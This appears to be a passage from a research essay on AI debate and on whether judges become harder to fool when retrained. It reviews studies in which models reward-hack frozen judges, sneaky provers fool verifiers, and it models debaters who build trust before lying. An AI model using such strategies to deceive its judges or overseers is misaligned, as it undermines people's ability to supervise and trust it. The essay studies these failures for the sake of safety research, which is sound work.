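Untrained readers are still poor at telling AI writing from human writing. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people judged news articles by humans and by six AI models, and their ratings of the two kinds of article didn't differ significantly. Experienced readers can do much better. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), five people who often used AI models for writing or editing read 300 articles, half of them by AI, and their majority verdict was wrong on only one. Four people with little or no experience of writing with AI did little better than chance on the 60 articles they read, though they felt confident.

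The researchers then paid each expert for a list of the clues they used, combined the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro, an OpenAI model, to write articles that would fool a reader who followed the guidebook. The experts' majority verdict was still right on all 60 articles in that round. The instructions removed some clues but left others, and they may have added one, since the resulting articles used titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." much more often than human authors did.

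One of the five experts, however, did badly against o1-pro. This expert had detected 87% to 100% of the AI articles in each of the first three rounds, but then treated contractions and slang, which o1-pro used freely, as signs of a human author. The expert detected only 17% of the ordinary o1-pro articles and none of the disguised ones. Another expert, who relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary, detected 97% of the articles by GPT-4o but only 80% of those by Claude, another company's model, and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude round.

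The group of five succeeded because its members looked for different things. One noticed that AI articles kept using the names Emily and Sarah, another looked at how naturally quotations read, and another at whether the details had a purpose. An article had to fool at least three of them to fool the majority, a protection that a single judge who relies mainly on one cue doesn't have.

### What separates the two results?

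The two groups of readers learned their cues in different ways. Most people in the profile experiments had probably never tested their ideas about AI writing. The experts got no feedback during their study, but they used ChatGPT in their everyday writing and knew which text came from it, so they had already seen thousands of correctly labelled examples. This is an inference from the experts' backgrounds, and they may also have been more careful readers. Russell and colleagues recruited four of them because they resembled an earlier participant who had done very well.

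The attacks also differed. Jakesch and colleagues selected text using models of how people actually judged, which captured habits people might not know they had. The guidebook contained only the clues the experts could describe, and o1-pro never learned which articles had succeeded. The experts therefore withstood one informed attempt to fool them, which is much easier than withstanding thousands of rounds of training on their verdicts. Debate training would be more like the attack on the profile readers, except that it would continue after the judge had adapted.

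These readers also had no honest debater to point out when an apparent lie was only a misreading, so neither text experiment can show how much an opponent would help.

Learning removes a weakness when feedback corrects a bad habit the judge already had, or when the judge learns a check that liars can't pass without giving up the lie. It adds a weakness when the judge learns a cue that liars can drop more easily than honest debaters can, and keeps relying on it while the debaters train on the judge's verdicts. The same training course can do both. For example, it might teach judges to stop trusting speakers for being fluent and start trusting them for quoting a lot.

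Researchers could test whether judges' rules of thumb can be exploited before using trained judges to reward debaters. They would ask the judges to write down their rules, give the list to the dishonest debaters, and have both trained judges and novices judge the resulting debates. If the trained judges are still more accurate, much of what they learned is probably how to check claims. If the novices do better, the training has mostly taught cues that a liar can fake. To find habits that the judges can't describe, the researchers would also have to let the debaters practise against the judges' actual verdicts.

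## Do AI judges become harder to fool when they are retrained?

Debaters can train on an AI judge's verdicts for thousands of steps, so they get far more practice against it than they could against any human judge. Developers can freeze the judge and rely on the debate itself to keep it from being fooled, or they can retrain it as the debaters improve. Like a person who learns from one debate to the next, a judge that is repeatedly retrained needs feedback to learn from.

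### Two training loops

Let θ stand for the debaters' weights and φ for the judge's. With a frozen judge, φ never changes, and each training step has three parts:

1. Debaters with weights θ produce a transcript x.
2. The judge gives a verdict, v = J(x, φ).
3. The training algorithm turns v into rewards and adjusts θ.

Nobody needs to know the correct answer at any point, so this loop can run on any question.

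Updating the judge adds a fourth part:

4. The training algorithm compares v with the correct answer y and adjusts φ, so that a similar transcript would get a verdict closer to y.

Here φ is the judge state s from the first section, the fourth part is the update rule U, and y is the feedback f. The update works only on questions where somebody can supply y. Developers also have to decide how often to update the judge. They can update it alongside the debaters, so that the debaters train against a judge that keeps changing. Or they can work in rounds, where the debaters first train against a frozen judge and a new judge then trains on what they produced.

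### A frozen judge at Google DeepMind

Kenton and colleagues used a frozen judge because they expect developers to use each generation of AI models to judge the next. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the smaller and weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge solved about 66% of them on its own. The model in training started slightly below that accuracy and soon passed it. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement, except in a comparison run that rewarded the model directly for being right.

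In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge read it without hearing from a critic. The reward kept rising, but the accuracy of the solutions peaked and then fell. Thirty per cent of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained the same kind of deceptive text, unrelated to the mathematics. By the 60% mark, nearly all of them did. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although its weights had not changed.

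With a critic, the judge remained able to tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Peak accuracy on problems held out from training was 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for training on the correct answers. Debate therefore recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 45%

of the gap, which amounts to about two percentage points. The 45% is a rough figure. If debate's true peak were at the lower end of its 95% interval, 73.7%, and the other two figures stayed the same, the share would be 23%. The figure for training on correct answers also comes from a single run.

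Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the higher peak. Without an answer key, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they can't stop training in time. However, the debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the model to write solutions. Slower training may have delayed some of the hacking, although it would not obviously explain the higher peak.

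The word limits described earlier kept the critic from winning almost every debate, but it still relied partly on emphatic language and trivial objections. The researchers had instructed it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely did by late in training, because it received more reward for attacking. Kenton and colleagues now think the critic will hack the judge by default unless developers constrain the players.

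In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues hypothesise more generally that strong optimisation against "any fixed provider of reward, no matter how intelligent" will find and exploit flaws, unless something else in training prevents it. One of their side experiments suggests why. When they trained on only a fifth of the data, performance on new problems fell more for the model trained on correct answers than for the one trained to please the judge. Their explanation is that a mathematical skill helps with only some problems, whereas the same weakness in the judge may be exploitable on all of them.

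### Help from the debate instead of from learning

Kenton and colleagues still prefer debate to continually updating the source of reward. They think debate is more likely to keep working as models become more capable, because the critic is the same model as the one being supervised and improves with it. A judge that learns is limited by what a weaker model can learn.

To test how far debate can make up for a poor judge, they turned off Flash Lite's hidden reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than fifty words. The baseline model hacked this weakened judge faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the first debater answer the critic helped more. With this extra turn, the solutions became nearly as accurate as with the standard judge and a single critique. The judge's performance still declined at about the same rate as in that setting, but from a lower starting point.

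A judge that cannot learn may also limit what the critic learns. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with the correct answers. It soon learned to classify solutions as right or wrong, but it improved slowly when they instead rewarded it for convincing the frozen judge of the truth. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy or that the judge was too resistant to changing its initial verdict. A judge that could learn might learn that this critic was usually right. But if it came to trust critics in general, it would be easier to fool once the critic was again rewarded for winning.

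### Better answers from a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems, in which a weaker AI judge also decided between a model that proposed solutions and a critic. The solutions became more accurate during training, but the judge became less reliable because the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues think the other researchers limited the proposing model's reasoning to 768 tokens (fragments of words) because it had almost mastered these problems before training began.

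A judge can become less accurate while the solutions it rewards get better. Suppose 70 of every 100 solutions are right. A harsh judge, misled by the critic, accepts 30% of the right solutions and 10% of the wrong ones, so 48 of its 100 verdicts are correct. A gullible judge accepts 90% of both kinds, so 66 of its verdicts are correct. The gullible judge is more accurate, but its rewards don't train the model to solve the problem, because right and wrong solutions are equally likely to be accepted. The harsh judge still gives right solutions three times the average reward of wrong ones.

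For this reason, accuracy is a poor guide to whether a judge needs retraining. Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient instead:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right solutions it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1. The harsh judge in the example scores (21 × 27 − 3 × 49) / √(24 × 70 × 30 × 76), or about 0.21, and the gullible one scores 0.

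A harsh judge is still a problem if anyone wants to use its verdicts, for example to check solutions after training. It also gives a weaker signal than a good judge, and further training of the critic may remove even the remaining difference in how the judge treats right and wrong solutions.

### What would a judge need to learn?

Debate can help an untrained judge, but only under certain conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, without training any of the models. The stronger model proposed an answer and, in debate, also acted as a critic that could agree or disagree with that answer. Each judge's score averaged how well it identified right answers and how well it identified wrong ones. Under the main prompts, debate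 raised this score by 14 to 16 percentage points over consultancy in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where it failed, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's objections instead of checking them. These judges checked less when there was a critic, by tens of percentage points. The researchers say five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

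In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later account with an added mathematics setting, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) conclude that debate helps when the weak judge is above a capability threshold, similar to the one Irving and Askell proposed for human judges. This suggests that retraining would have to teach the judge checking skills, such as running a critic's counterexample through the program, and not just how often its critic had been right.

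### Training the judge before the debates

Developers can also train a judge first and then freeze it. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, did this with GPT-4 Turbo. Before training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although half of them were arguing for the wrong answer. Fine-tuning it on human verdicts collected by Michael et al. and Khan et al. made it more accurate and better calibrated. The researchers then trained a much smaller model, based on Llama 3, to win debates before this judge. The judge never trained on that model's transcripts.

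On 433 questions about short stories, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with the same debaters before this training. Since the judge had not changed, the improvement must have come from the debates. Training consultants the same way made no clear difference to the judge's accuracy.

The debaters had learned to quote 96% more words from the story, while the consultants quoted 70% fewer, though that drop was barely significant. The debaters may have been providing better evidence, or they may have been exploiting a bias toward quotations that the judge had learned from human verdicts. Arnesen and colleagues tested this by showing the transcripts to an untrained judge, GPT-4o. The win rates of different versions of the debater before the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. The consultants seem to have learned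 tricks that worked mainly on one judge, and the debaters something more general. Both judges are OpenAI models and could still share a bias toward quotations, but that alone would not explain why the judge became more accurate.

This is encouraging for frozen judges, but the debaters were small and had only two rounds of training. The baseline model in the DeepMind study also improved at first, then began to hack the judge.

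### Training the judge alongside the debaters

A year earlier, Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, had trained a judge in parallel with its debaters. All the models were versions of Anthropic's Claude 2. Each debater wrote one argument about a story without seeing its opponent's, and the judge saw only the question, the two answers and the two arguments. The debaters learned from the judge's verdicts, and the judge learned from the correct answers. Training used 1,586 questions and testing used 500.

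The judge's accuracy on the test questions rose from 73.1% at the start to 74.7% after 25 training steps and 77.7% after 50. A second model, trained on the same questions and answers without the arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the judge had learned something about evaluating arguments, not just what correct answers tend to look like. Each figure covers debates by both weaker and stronger versions of the debater, so the improvement is unlikely to come from better debaters. The judge also became less likely to be misled when one debater was stronger than the other.

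These results show that a judge can keep improving while its debaters train to persuade it. To find out whether the judge also becomes harder to fool, researchers would have to train a new opponent against it and measure how long the opponent takes to find a weakness.

### Retraining against deliberate liars

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran such a test at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They adapted a game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021 and tried in toy settings. A prover writes a solution to a grade-school mathematics problem, and a smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely the solution is to be correct. The prover earns a high reward for convincing the verifier of a correct solution when its role is "helpful", or of an incorrect one when its role is "sneaky". The verifier reads one solution at a time and nobody points out the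 errors, so the game is closer to consultancy than to debate.

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of each round, the verifier trains on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, labeled using the known answers. The prover then trains against this verifier in both roles. In the next round, some of the prover's new solutions replace older ones in the verifier's training data.

Both models return to their original weights at the start of each round, so the judge state in this game is just the collection of past solutions written to persuade the verifier. Every round uses the same amount of training, so a later verifier has not trained for longer, only on better examples, including deceptive solutions that fooled earlier verifiers. Solutions from all earlier rounds stay in the mixture, which should make it harder for the sneaky prover to succeed by returning to an old trick.

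To measure robustness, Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against the verifiers from each round and counted the training steps until a prover found a reliable way to deceive them. The number generally rose from round to round. When the verifier was pretrained with a hundredth of the prover's computing power, the attacks succeeded in round 0, but none worked within 8,000 steps in later rounds. When it was pretrained with a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack continued to work until round 4.

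Robustness did not rise under all conditions:

| Training condition | What happened over the rounds |
|---|---|
| Main reward scheme, verifier with about 1/1,000 to 1/60 of the prover's computing power | Verifiers generally became harder to fool |
| Main scheme, verifier with 1/10,000 of the prover's computing power | Training became unstable and produced weak provers |
| Main scheme, verifier as large as the prover | Verifiers did not become more robust |
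| Reward that puts having the right or wrong answer for the role ahead of being convincing | The sneaky prover needed fewer steps from round 1 to round 3, and more from round 5 |
| Reward for being convincing only, with no roles | Resistance to this kind of training generally rose, but resistance to other attacks rose only sometimes |

Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it. This matters for plans to use the most capable model available as the judge. The researchers explain the result for the reward scheme in the fourth row differently. The helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed distinct styles, so a verifier could tell them apart without learning to recognise errors. Even with perfect feedback, the verifier seems to have learned surface cues, as human judges sometimes do.

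The main result should also be treated with caution, because the researchers chose the mixture of old and new solutions partly by checking whether it made robustness rise over the rounds. They checked this for the verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power, so an increase at that size is partly what they selected for. They used the same mixture for the other sizes without adjusting it, so those results are better evidence.

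Retraining also made the lies subtler. Convincing wrong solutions often had several obvious mistakes in early rounds, but in later rounds they usually had one subtle flaw in an otherwise sound argument. As the rounds went on, people who had 45 seconds per solution became better at judging the helpful prover's work but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The result for the sneaky prover comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. If that result holds, a retrained AI judge is fooled less often, but people would find it harder to catch the lies it misses.

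### Where do the correct labels come from?

Radhakrishnan, like Kirchner and colleagues, could retrain judges because answer keys were available, but debate is meant for questions that have no answer key. Kenton and colleagues point out that if developers had the correct answers to all their training questions, they would simply reward the model for being right.

People could supply the labels instead. This works if they are better judges than the AI or have more time, but they would miss the most convincing lies. If developers collect 1,000 solutions, half of them wrong, and human labellers miss 30% of the wrong ones, the judge would train on 150 false solutions marked as correct. If lies become subtler from round to round, the labels will become less reliable as the judge needs more correction.

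A stronger AI model could also supply them. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which a "gold-standard" AI judge provided the training data for other judges. Only the judges that reasoned step by step before deciding produced models that the gold-standard judge rated highly. To be effective, they had to learn from the gold-standard judge's reasoning as well as its final verdicts. People learning to detect lies likewise gained more from instruction than from feedback alone.

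But the models trained with the reasoning judges earned their high ratings by learning to write adversarial outputs, which score well by exploiting weaknesses in the judge. These outputs also did well on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark with an AI judge, and exposed weaknesses in strong models such as GPT-4.1. A stronger model's verdicts therefore can't replace an answer key, because a judge trained on them will learn the stronger model's mistakes as if they were correct. The paper recommends continuing to improve AI judges through adversarial training, revised instructions and combining several judges. For tasks without clear answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest using a stronger judge only to measure the results, not in training.

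Debaters can also supply training data. Kenton and colleagues contrast their frozen judge with work by Lang, Huang and Li (2025), who fine-tuned a weak supervisor on data from strong debaters. This trains the supervisor on strong arguments, but developers still need a reliable way to label which side was right.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest using signals that don't require labels, such as whether different solutions to a problem agree and how convincing they are. Agreement can reveal occasional mistakes, but not an error that the model makes every time. Convincingness is a risky signal because it is what a sneaky prover is trained to maximise.

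The remaining option is to train on questions with known answers and hope that the skill transfers. Radhakrishnan proposes training a judge and debaters together on a range of such tasks, then moving to a new task, freezing the judge and training the debaters further. Researchers would know the answers to the new task but would use them only to check the results. The judge can learn from its mistakes in the first stage, but once frozen it is again a fixed source of reward, and if Kenton and colleagues' hypothesis is right, the debaters will eventually find its weaknesses. How long that takes would show how well the first stage had protected the judge.

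### What wrong verdicts cost the debaters

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* shows that a judge's occasional mistakes can do more damage than mistakes in ordinary machine learning, even if most verdicts are right. In its model, the debaters never see the correct answers and don't know how the judge decides, so they have to work it out from the verdicts.

Wrong verdicts can cause more mistakes in debate than in ordinary online learning, where the learner hears the correct answer after each prediction. Suppose that k verdicts are wrong, and that the best deterministic learner could be forced to give at most d wrong answers if every verdict were right. In ordinary online learning, k wrong labels lead to about k extra mistakes, plus terms that grow more slowly. In debate, some problems force every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. If d is 10, each wrong verdict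 can lead to about ten times as many mistakes as if d were 1. The result holds even when the debaters cooperate to find the truth, so removing competition would not prevent these extra mistakes.

The theory assumes a fixed judge with occasional errors, but it gives a rough way to compare a frozen judge with one that improves. Suppose a frozen judge is wrong in 5% of 10,000 debates, or 500 times, while a retrained judge is wrong in 10% of the first 1,000 debates and 1% of the rest, or 190 times. The worst-case damage is proportional to the number of errors, k, so it would be about 2.6 times as large with the frozen judge, even though the retrained judge started out worse. If the debaters learned to exploit the frozen judge, its error rate would rise and the difference would grow. But retraining on bad labels could also raise the retrained judge's error rate, and the worst-case damage would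 rise in proportion.

Even with a perfectly reliable judge, a debater can keep giving wrong answers. In one of the paper's examples, a debater proposes a wrong answer, and its opponent could refute it but happens to choose a reply that doesn't. The judge correctly rules that the answer has survived the debate, so the debater has no reason to change it and repeats it in every later round. On average, this leads to wrong answers in at least a quarter of all rounds. If the opponent instead avoids every preventable loss, the expected total is no more than 1.5 wrong answers, however long the debates continue. Retraining the judge would make no difference here, because it made no mistake and the transcript never included the objection that would have exposed the wrong answer.

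## How does a judge's memory change what the debaters are rewarded for?

Debaters who train against a judge look for weaknesses the judge already has. If the judge remembers earlier debates, a debater may also be able to create a weakness, because its arguments in one debate can change the verdict in a later one.

### When one debate can pay for another

Suppose a judge starts debate t in state sₜ, reads the transcript xₜ and ends in state sₜ₊₁. Let rₜ be one debater's reward for that debate. A debater whose training covers a whole series of debates maximises

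r₁ + δr₂ + δ²r₃ + …

where δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of a reward that comes one debate later. With a fixed judge, what the debater writes in the first debate affects only r₁, so every debate is a separate game, as the fixed-judge proofs assume. With a judge who remembers, it also affects s₂, and through s₂ the later rewards. The debater may then gain by giving up some of r₁.

A debater can gain this way only if it meets the judge again, and only if the change in the judge helps it more than it helps its opponents. A persistent identity makes this easier because the judge can come to trust a particular debater. The reward also has to cover more than one debate. Kenton and colleagues scored each exchange separately (δ = 0), so training gave the debaters no credit for anything that happened later. Self-play also weakens the incentive. If copies of one model argue both sides and their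 rewards always add up to 1, the model's average reward is ½ whatever state the judge is in.

Selection can restore the incentive even when δ is 0. Suppose developers test several versions of a debater in 100 debates each, against the same opponent but with a separate judge for each version, and keep the version with the most wins. An ordinary version wins 50. Another version wins only 45% of its first 20 debates, because it uses them to make the judge credulous, but then wins 60% of the other 80. It finishes with 57 wins, so the developers keep it. Training on single debates would have discouraged its early behaviour, which lost more often than it won.

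*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes the general problem. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. For example, a recommendation system scored on predicting users' clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. The paper calls an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it weren't there, and warns that a new learning algorithm or training regime can reveal it. In debate, adding a tournament like the one above could be such a change. The paper recommends managing incentives because this can discourage whole classes of manipulation without anyone having to list them.

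### Eight honest debates and a lie

Trust is the simplest kind of judge state that a debater might build up on purpose. Suppose a judge starts with no idea how often a certain debater is honest, and treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After h honest debates and l dishonest ones, the judge expects the debater to be honest next time with probability

(h + 1) / (h + l + 2)

The judge accepts any claim the opponent fails to refute, but only after this figure reaches 0.9. The figure starts at 0.5, reaches 0.83 after four honest debates, and reaches (8 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.9 after eight.

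If honesty lowers the debater's reward by an average of 0.05 per debate, the debater loses 0.4 over the eight debates. In the ninth, it makes a false claim that its opponent can't refute in the time available, and the judge's trust raises its chance of winning from 50% to 90%. The lie gains 0.4 if the ninth debate counts as much as the others, so the debater breaks even, and 0.8 if it counts double.

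These figures assume that later rewards count in full. With δ = 0.9, a debater would have to gain about 0.66 from the lie to make up for the eight honest debates, so waiting to lie in a double-stakes debate would still be worthwhile. With δ = 0.8, the debater would have to gain about 1.24, which is more than a lie can gain in a double-stakes debate.

If the judge learns of the lie, its estimate of the debater's honesty falls to 9/11, or 0.82, and nine more honest debates bring it back to 0.9. The debater can then lie again, and keep lying in one debate out of ten. The judge's estimate is accurate throughout, since the debater is honest about 90% of the time, but the judge wrongly assumes that the debater is equally honest when more is at stake. If the judge never learns of the lie, the estimate rises to 10/11, and the debater can lie again without more honest debates first.

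The economics paper *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models this pattern. One agent must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain, and only actions can demonstrate reliability. The other agent therefore benefits from building a reputation by giving accurate and valuable information, and in some situations it benefits from using that reputation to deceive. Similarly, a debater that wants the judge's trust has a reason to be honest for eight debates, and the trust it earns makes a lie in the ninth effective.

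Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) tested this with people in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*. Each receiver was paired with the same sender for twenty periods. The sender was either a machine that always told the truth or a person who gained when the receiver was wrong. In each period, the sender told the receiver about the state of the world, and the receiver stated a belief and then learned whether the sender had lied. The fifth period counted more than the others. About a quarter of the time, the human senders told the truth until the fifth period and then lied. This strategy earned more on average than the others they used. Most receivers who had not yet caught a lie were not cautious in the fifth period. The receivers had no second speaker to warn them, so the experiment is closer to consultancy than to debate.

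Reputation can also change the kind of lies people tell. The economist Marie Claire Villeval co-wrote a paper on a financial market experiment in which people with a reputation to protect replaced lies that others could detect with lies they could deny. A debater whose judge keeps a tally of proven lies has the same reason to prefer a misleading quotation to an invented fact.

If debaters are anonymous, they have little reason to build trust in order to betray it later. When a judge can't tell a hundred debaters apart and keeps one tally for all of them, a debater that stays honest gives up everything it could have gained by lying, but receives only about a hundredth of the trust it creates. However, a debater that lies does little harm to its own prospects, so anonymity also removes a reason to be honest. Removing names doesn't help much if the judge can recognise a debater by its style,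 or if all hundred debaters are copies of one model.

### What a strategist can gain from a learner

The judge in this example follows a crude rule, and a judge that learned better might be harder to exploit. Research on repeated games examines how much better it would have to learn.

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who repeatedly offers an item to the same buyer. The item's value to the buyer changes from round to round, and a learning algorithm chooses the buyer's bids. Against many common algorithms, the seller can collect almost the item's full value to the buyer by giving it away free for high bids early on, then charging very high prices near the end. If that value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 dollar, this strategy earns an average of almost 50 cents per round, while the best fixed price, 50 cents, earns an average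 of 25. The paper also presents another natural learning algorithm against which the seller can do no better than the fixed price.

Two measures of regret help to explain the difference. A learner chooses one action in each of T rounds. Let iₜ be its choice in round t, and r(i, t) the reward that action i would have earned in that round. Then

regret = maxᵢ Σₜ [r(i, t) − r(iₜ, t)]

swap regret = max_π Σₜ [r(π(iₜ), t) − r(iₜ, t)]

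Regret compares the learner's total with the total from playing one action in every round. Swap regret allows a different replacement for each action, through a rule π such as "whenever you gave no verdict, reject instead". A learner is no-regret, or no-swap-regret, if that regret, averaged per round, shrinks towards zero as T grows. The exploitable algorithms are mean-based, meaning they almost always choose an action whose total so far is the highest or close to it.

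*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) compares what a strategic player can earn against such a learner with the game's Stackelberg value, V, which is what the player would earn by publicly committing to the best possible strategy, random or not, and letting the other side respond as well as it can. The paper assumes that the learner has no redundant actions, meaning actions that some mix of its others would always match or beat.

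| Learner | Strategic player's long-run average |
|---|---|
| Any no-regret learner | Can get arbitrarily close to V, or better |
| No-regret learner in a constant-sum game | No more than V |
| No-regret learner with only two actions | No more than V |
| No-swap-regret learner | No more than V |
| Mean-based learner with three actions | More than V in some games |

The result for two actions applies to the trust example, where the judge either accepts an unrefuted claim or doesn't. A debater who openly committed to lying in a random tenth of its debates would be trusted every time. So if all lies were worth the same, building up trust in secret would gain the debater nothing extra. The debater profits because it can choose when to lie and the judge's tally ignores the stakes.

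With three actions, a strategist can gain by being patient even when every round is the same. Deng and colleagues prove this with an artificial game between a strategist and a learner. To make the game easier to follow, we can treat the strategist as an expert and the learner as a judge. In each cell, the expert's payoff comes first and the judge's second.

| | Accept | Reject | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
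| Honest expert | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Dishonest expert | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value for the expert is 0. Suppose the judge always chooses the response with the best total so far, and the expert is honest for 500 rounds and dishonest for the next 500. After the honest rounds, accepting has a total of 50, rejecting has −500 and giving no verdict has 0. The judge keeps accepting for about 50 dishonest rounds, until the total for accepting falls to 0. Giving no verdict then has the best total, and rejecting doesn't catch up until the end. The expert earns 2 in each of the remaining 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 over all 1,000 rounds.

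The judge ends with a total of 0 and no regret, since no single response used in every round would have done better. But its swap regret is 450, because the expert was dishonest in every round where the judge gave no verdict, and rejecting would have earned 1 each time. A no-swap-regret judge would eventually have learned this pattern.

Deng and colleagues treat the learner's running totals as a state that the strategist steers, much as a debater might steer s. They left open how to compute the best strategy. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) proves a hardness result for strategising against mean-based learners. This gives a judge little protection, because a single change of behaviour was enough to exploit the learner described above, and training may find a profitable strategy without finding the best one.

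### Can a judge learn in the safer way?

A judge also has to interpret messages from someone who knows more. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) extends the results to this case, in which a sender sees the state of the world and a receiver reads the sender's message before choosing an action. Against a no-swap-regret receiver, the sender's average gain above the Stackelberg value is at most proportional to the swap regret per round, even if the sender knows the receiver's algorithm and keeps changing strategy. Against a mean-based receiver, a sender can sometimes do much better, for example by using two messages consistently for half the rounds and then swapping their meanings. Similarly, a debater could quote at length only when it is honest, until the judge relies on this pattern, and then quote at length only when it lies.

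This opening comes from the judge's learning, not from occasional mistakes. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (2023), which Lin and Chen build on, shows that under certain conditions a sender gains little extra from a receiver who only approximately chooses the best response, but can sometimes gain much more from one who learns.

Real judges would struggle to meet the conditions for the guarantee. The receiver has to learn separately about each kind of message, and the known algorithms have an average swap regret on the order of

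A × √(S/T)

where A is the number of actions, S the number of different messages and T the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, a judge with three possible responses and ten kinds of transcript would have an average of 0.3 after 1,000 debates and 0.03 after 100,000. If every transcript counted as a different message, S would grow as fast as T and the average would never shrink. The judge therefore has to group transcripts by some of their features, and a debater can look for lies that fall into a trusted group.

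The guarantee also requires that the receiver have no private information. Lin and Chen cite games in which a strategist can exploit even a no-swap-regret learner who has such information, and a human judge may well know things the debaters don't. The algorithms also need feedback on their choices, which a judge can't get on questions that nobody can answer yet.

### The debaters are opponents, but the judge is not

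Debate is a zero-sum game, so neither debater can exploit the other in the long run if both are no-regret learners. It may therefore seem to be one of the constant-sum games where a learner is safe.

But the judge wants to be right, not to make a debater lose. If the judge gets 1 point for a correct verdict and a debater gets 1 point for winning, the two have 2 points between them when an honest debater wins, 1 when a dishonest debater wins, and none when an honest debater loses. The sum isn't constant, so that protection doesn't extend to the judge. A judge who only picks a winner has two actions and may be covered by the result for two actions, but judges who state probabilities, ask questions or request another round have more than two.

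The theorems also describe one strategist facing one learner, while a judge hears from two strategists who want opposite verdicts. An opponent can warn the judge that eight honest debates about minor matters prove little. It has a strong reason to do so in the ninth debate, when the warning could help it win. In the third debate, a warning would mostly benefit whoever argues in the ninth, so a debater who expects to be gone by then has little reason to give one.

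### A judge who has learned to expect honesty

Even if no debater tries to influence the judge, an accurate memory can make the judge's verdicts less useful for training. *How should AI debate be judged?* (abramdemski, 2020), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, raised this problem. Suppose one AI chooses its answer freely and a second AI must defend a different one. If training has worked, the first AI's answer is almost always right. A judge who reports honest beliefs will learn this and assume that the second AI's objections are probably lies.

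Suppose the judge has learned that the first debater is right 95% of the time. The second debater raises an objection that is five times as likely to come up when the first debater is wrong. The chance that the first debater is wrong is now

(0.05 × 5) / (0.05 × 5 + 0.95) ≈ 21%

so the judge still sides with the first debater. A judge who had started at 50% would have put the chance at 83% and sided with the second. The experienced judge is right to be sceptical of the objection, and will make fewer mistakes overall. But a first debater who starts to lie can now survive a good objection, so the verdicts no longer do much to keep it honest.

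In the post's example, the judge can add only two numbers at a time, and the debaters disagree about the sum of a long list. The first AI says 92. The second says 91 and gives sums of 50 and 41 for the two halves, so that the first AI can dispute one of them. The first AI refuses to discuss the halves and points out that first answers are usually right. The debate is too short to check the whole list, so the judge has little other evidence.

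Paul Christiano replied that judges can follow a rule instead of reporting what they believe. Under his rule, if nobody challenges a claim, the judge should assume that the debater who made it could have defended it in the time remaining, and a debater who justifies an answer should beat one who refuses. He expects this rule to lead to honest judging in the end if debate works, because the better answer will then win. Vanessa Kosoy defended honest judging but suggested using yes-or-no questions and assigning each debater a side. abramdemski agreed that this greatly reduces the problem, because the judge no longer has a reason to favour whoever answers first. Kosoy later added that even in a symmetric debate with free answers, a judge who is used to good answers might stop examining the arguments closely.

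Most experiments in the earlier sections assigned the sides at random, so their judges had no such reason to trust one debater over the other. The objection applies more directly to training in which one model proposes a solution and another criticises it. In the DeepMind study, about three quarters of the solutions were right at the peak of debate training. The frozen judge could not learn this from its verdicts, but a judge who kept learning might do so and then discount the critic.

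### When the judge's standards change

All of these examples have a right answer against which to measure the judge, but some debates are partly about values. Suppose a judge decides debates about how much risk a medical trial may impose on patients, and accepts a 1% chance of serious side effects at first but 5% after fifty debates. The judge may have learned how bad the disease is, or debaters who favoured risky trials may have worn the judge down.

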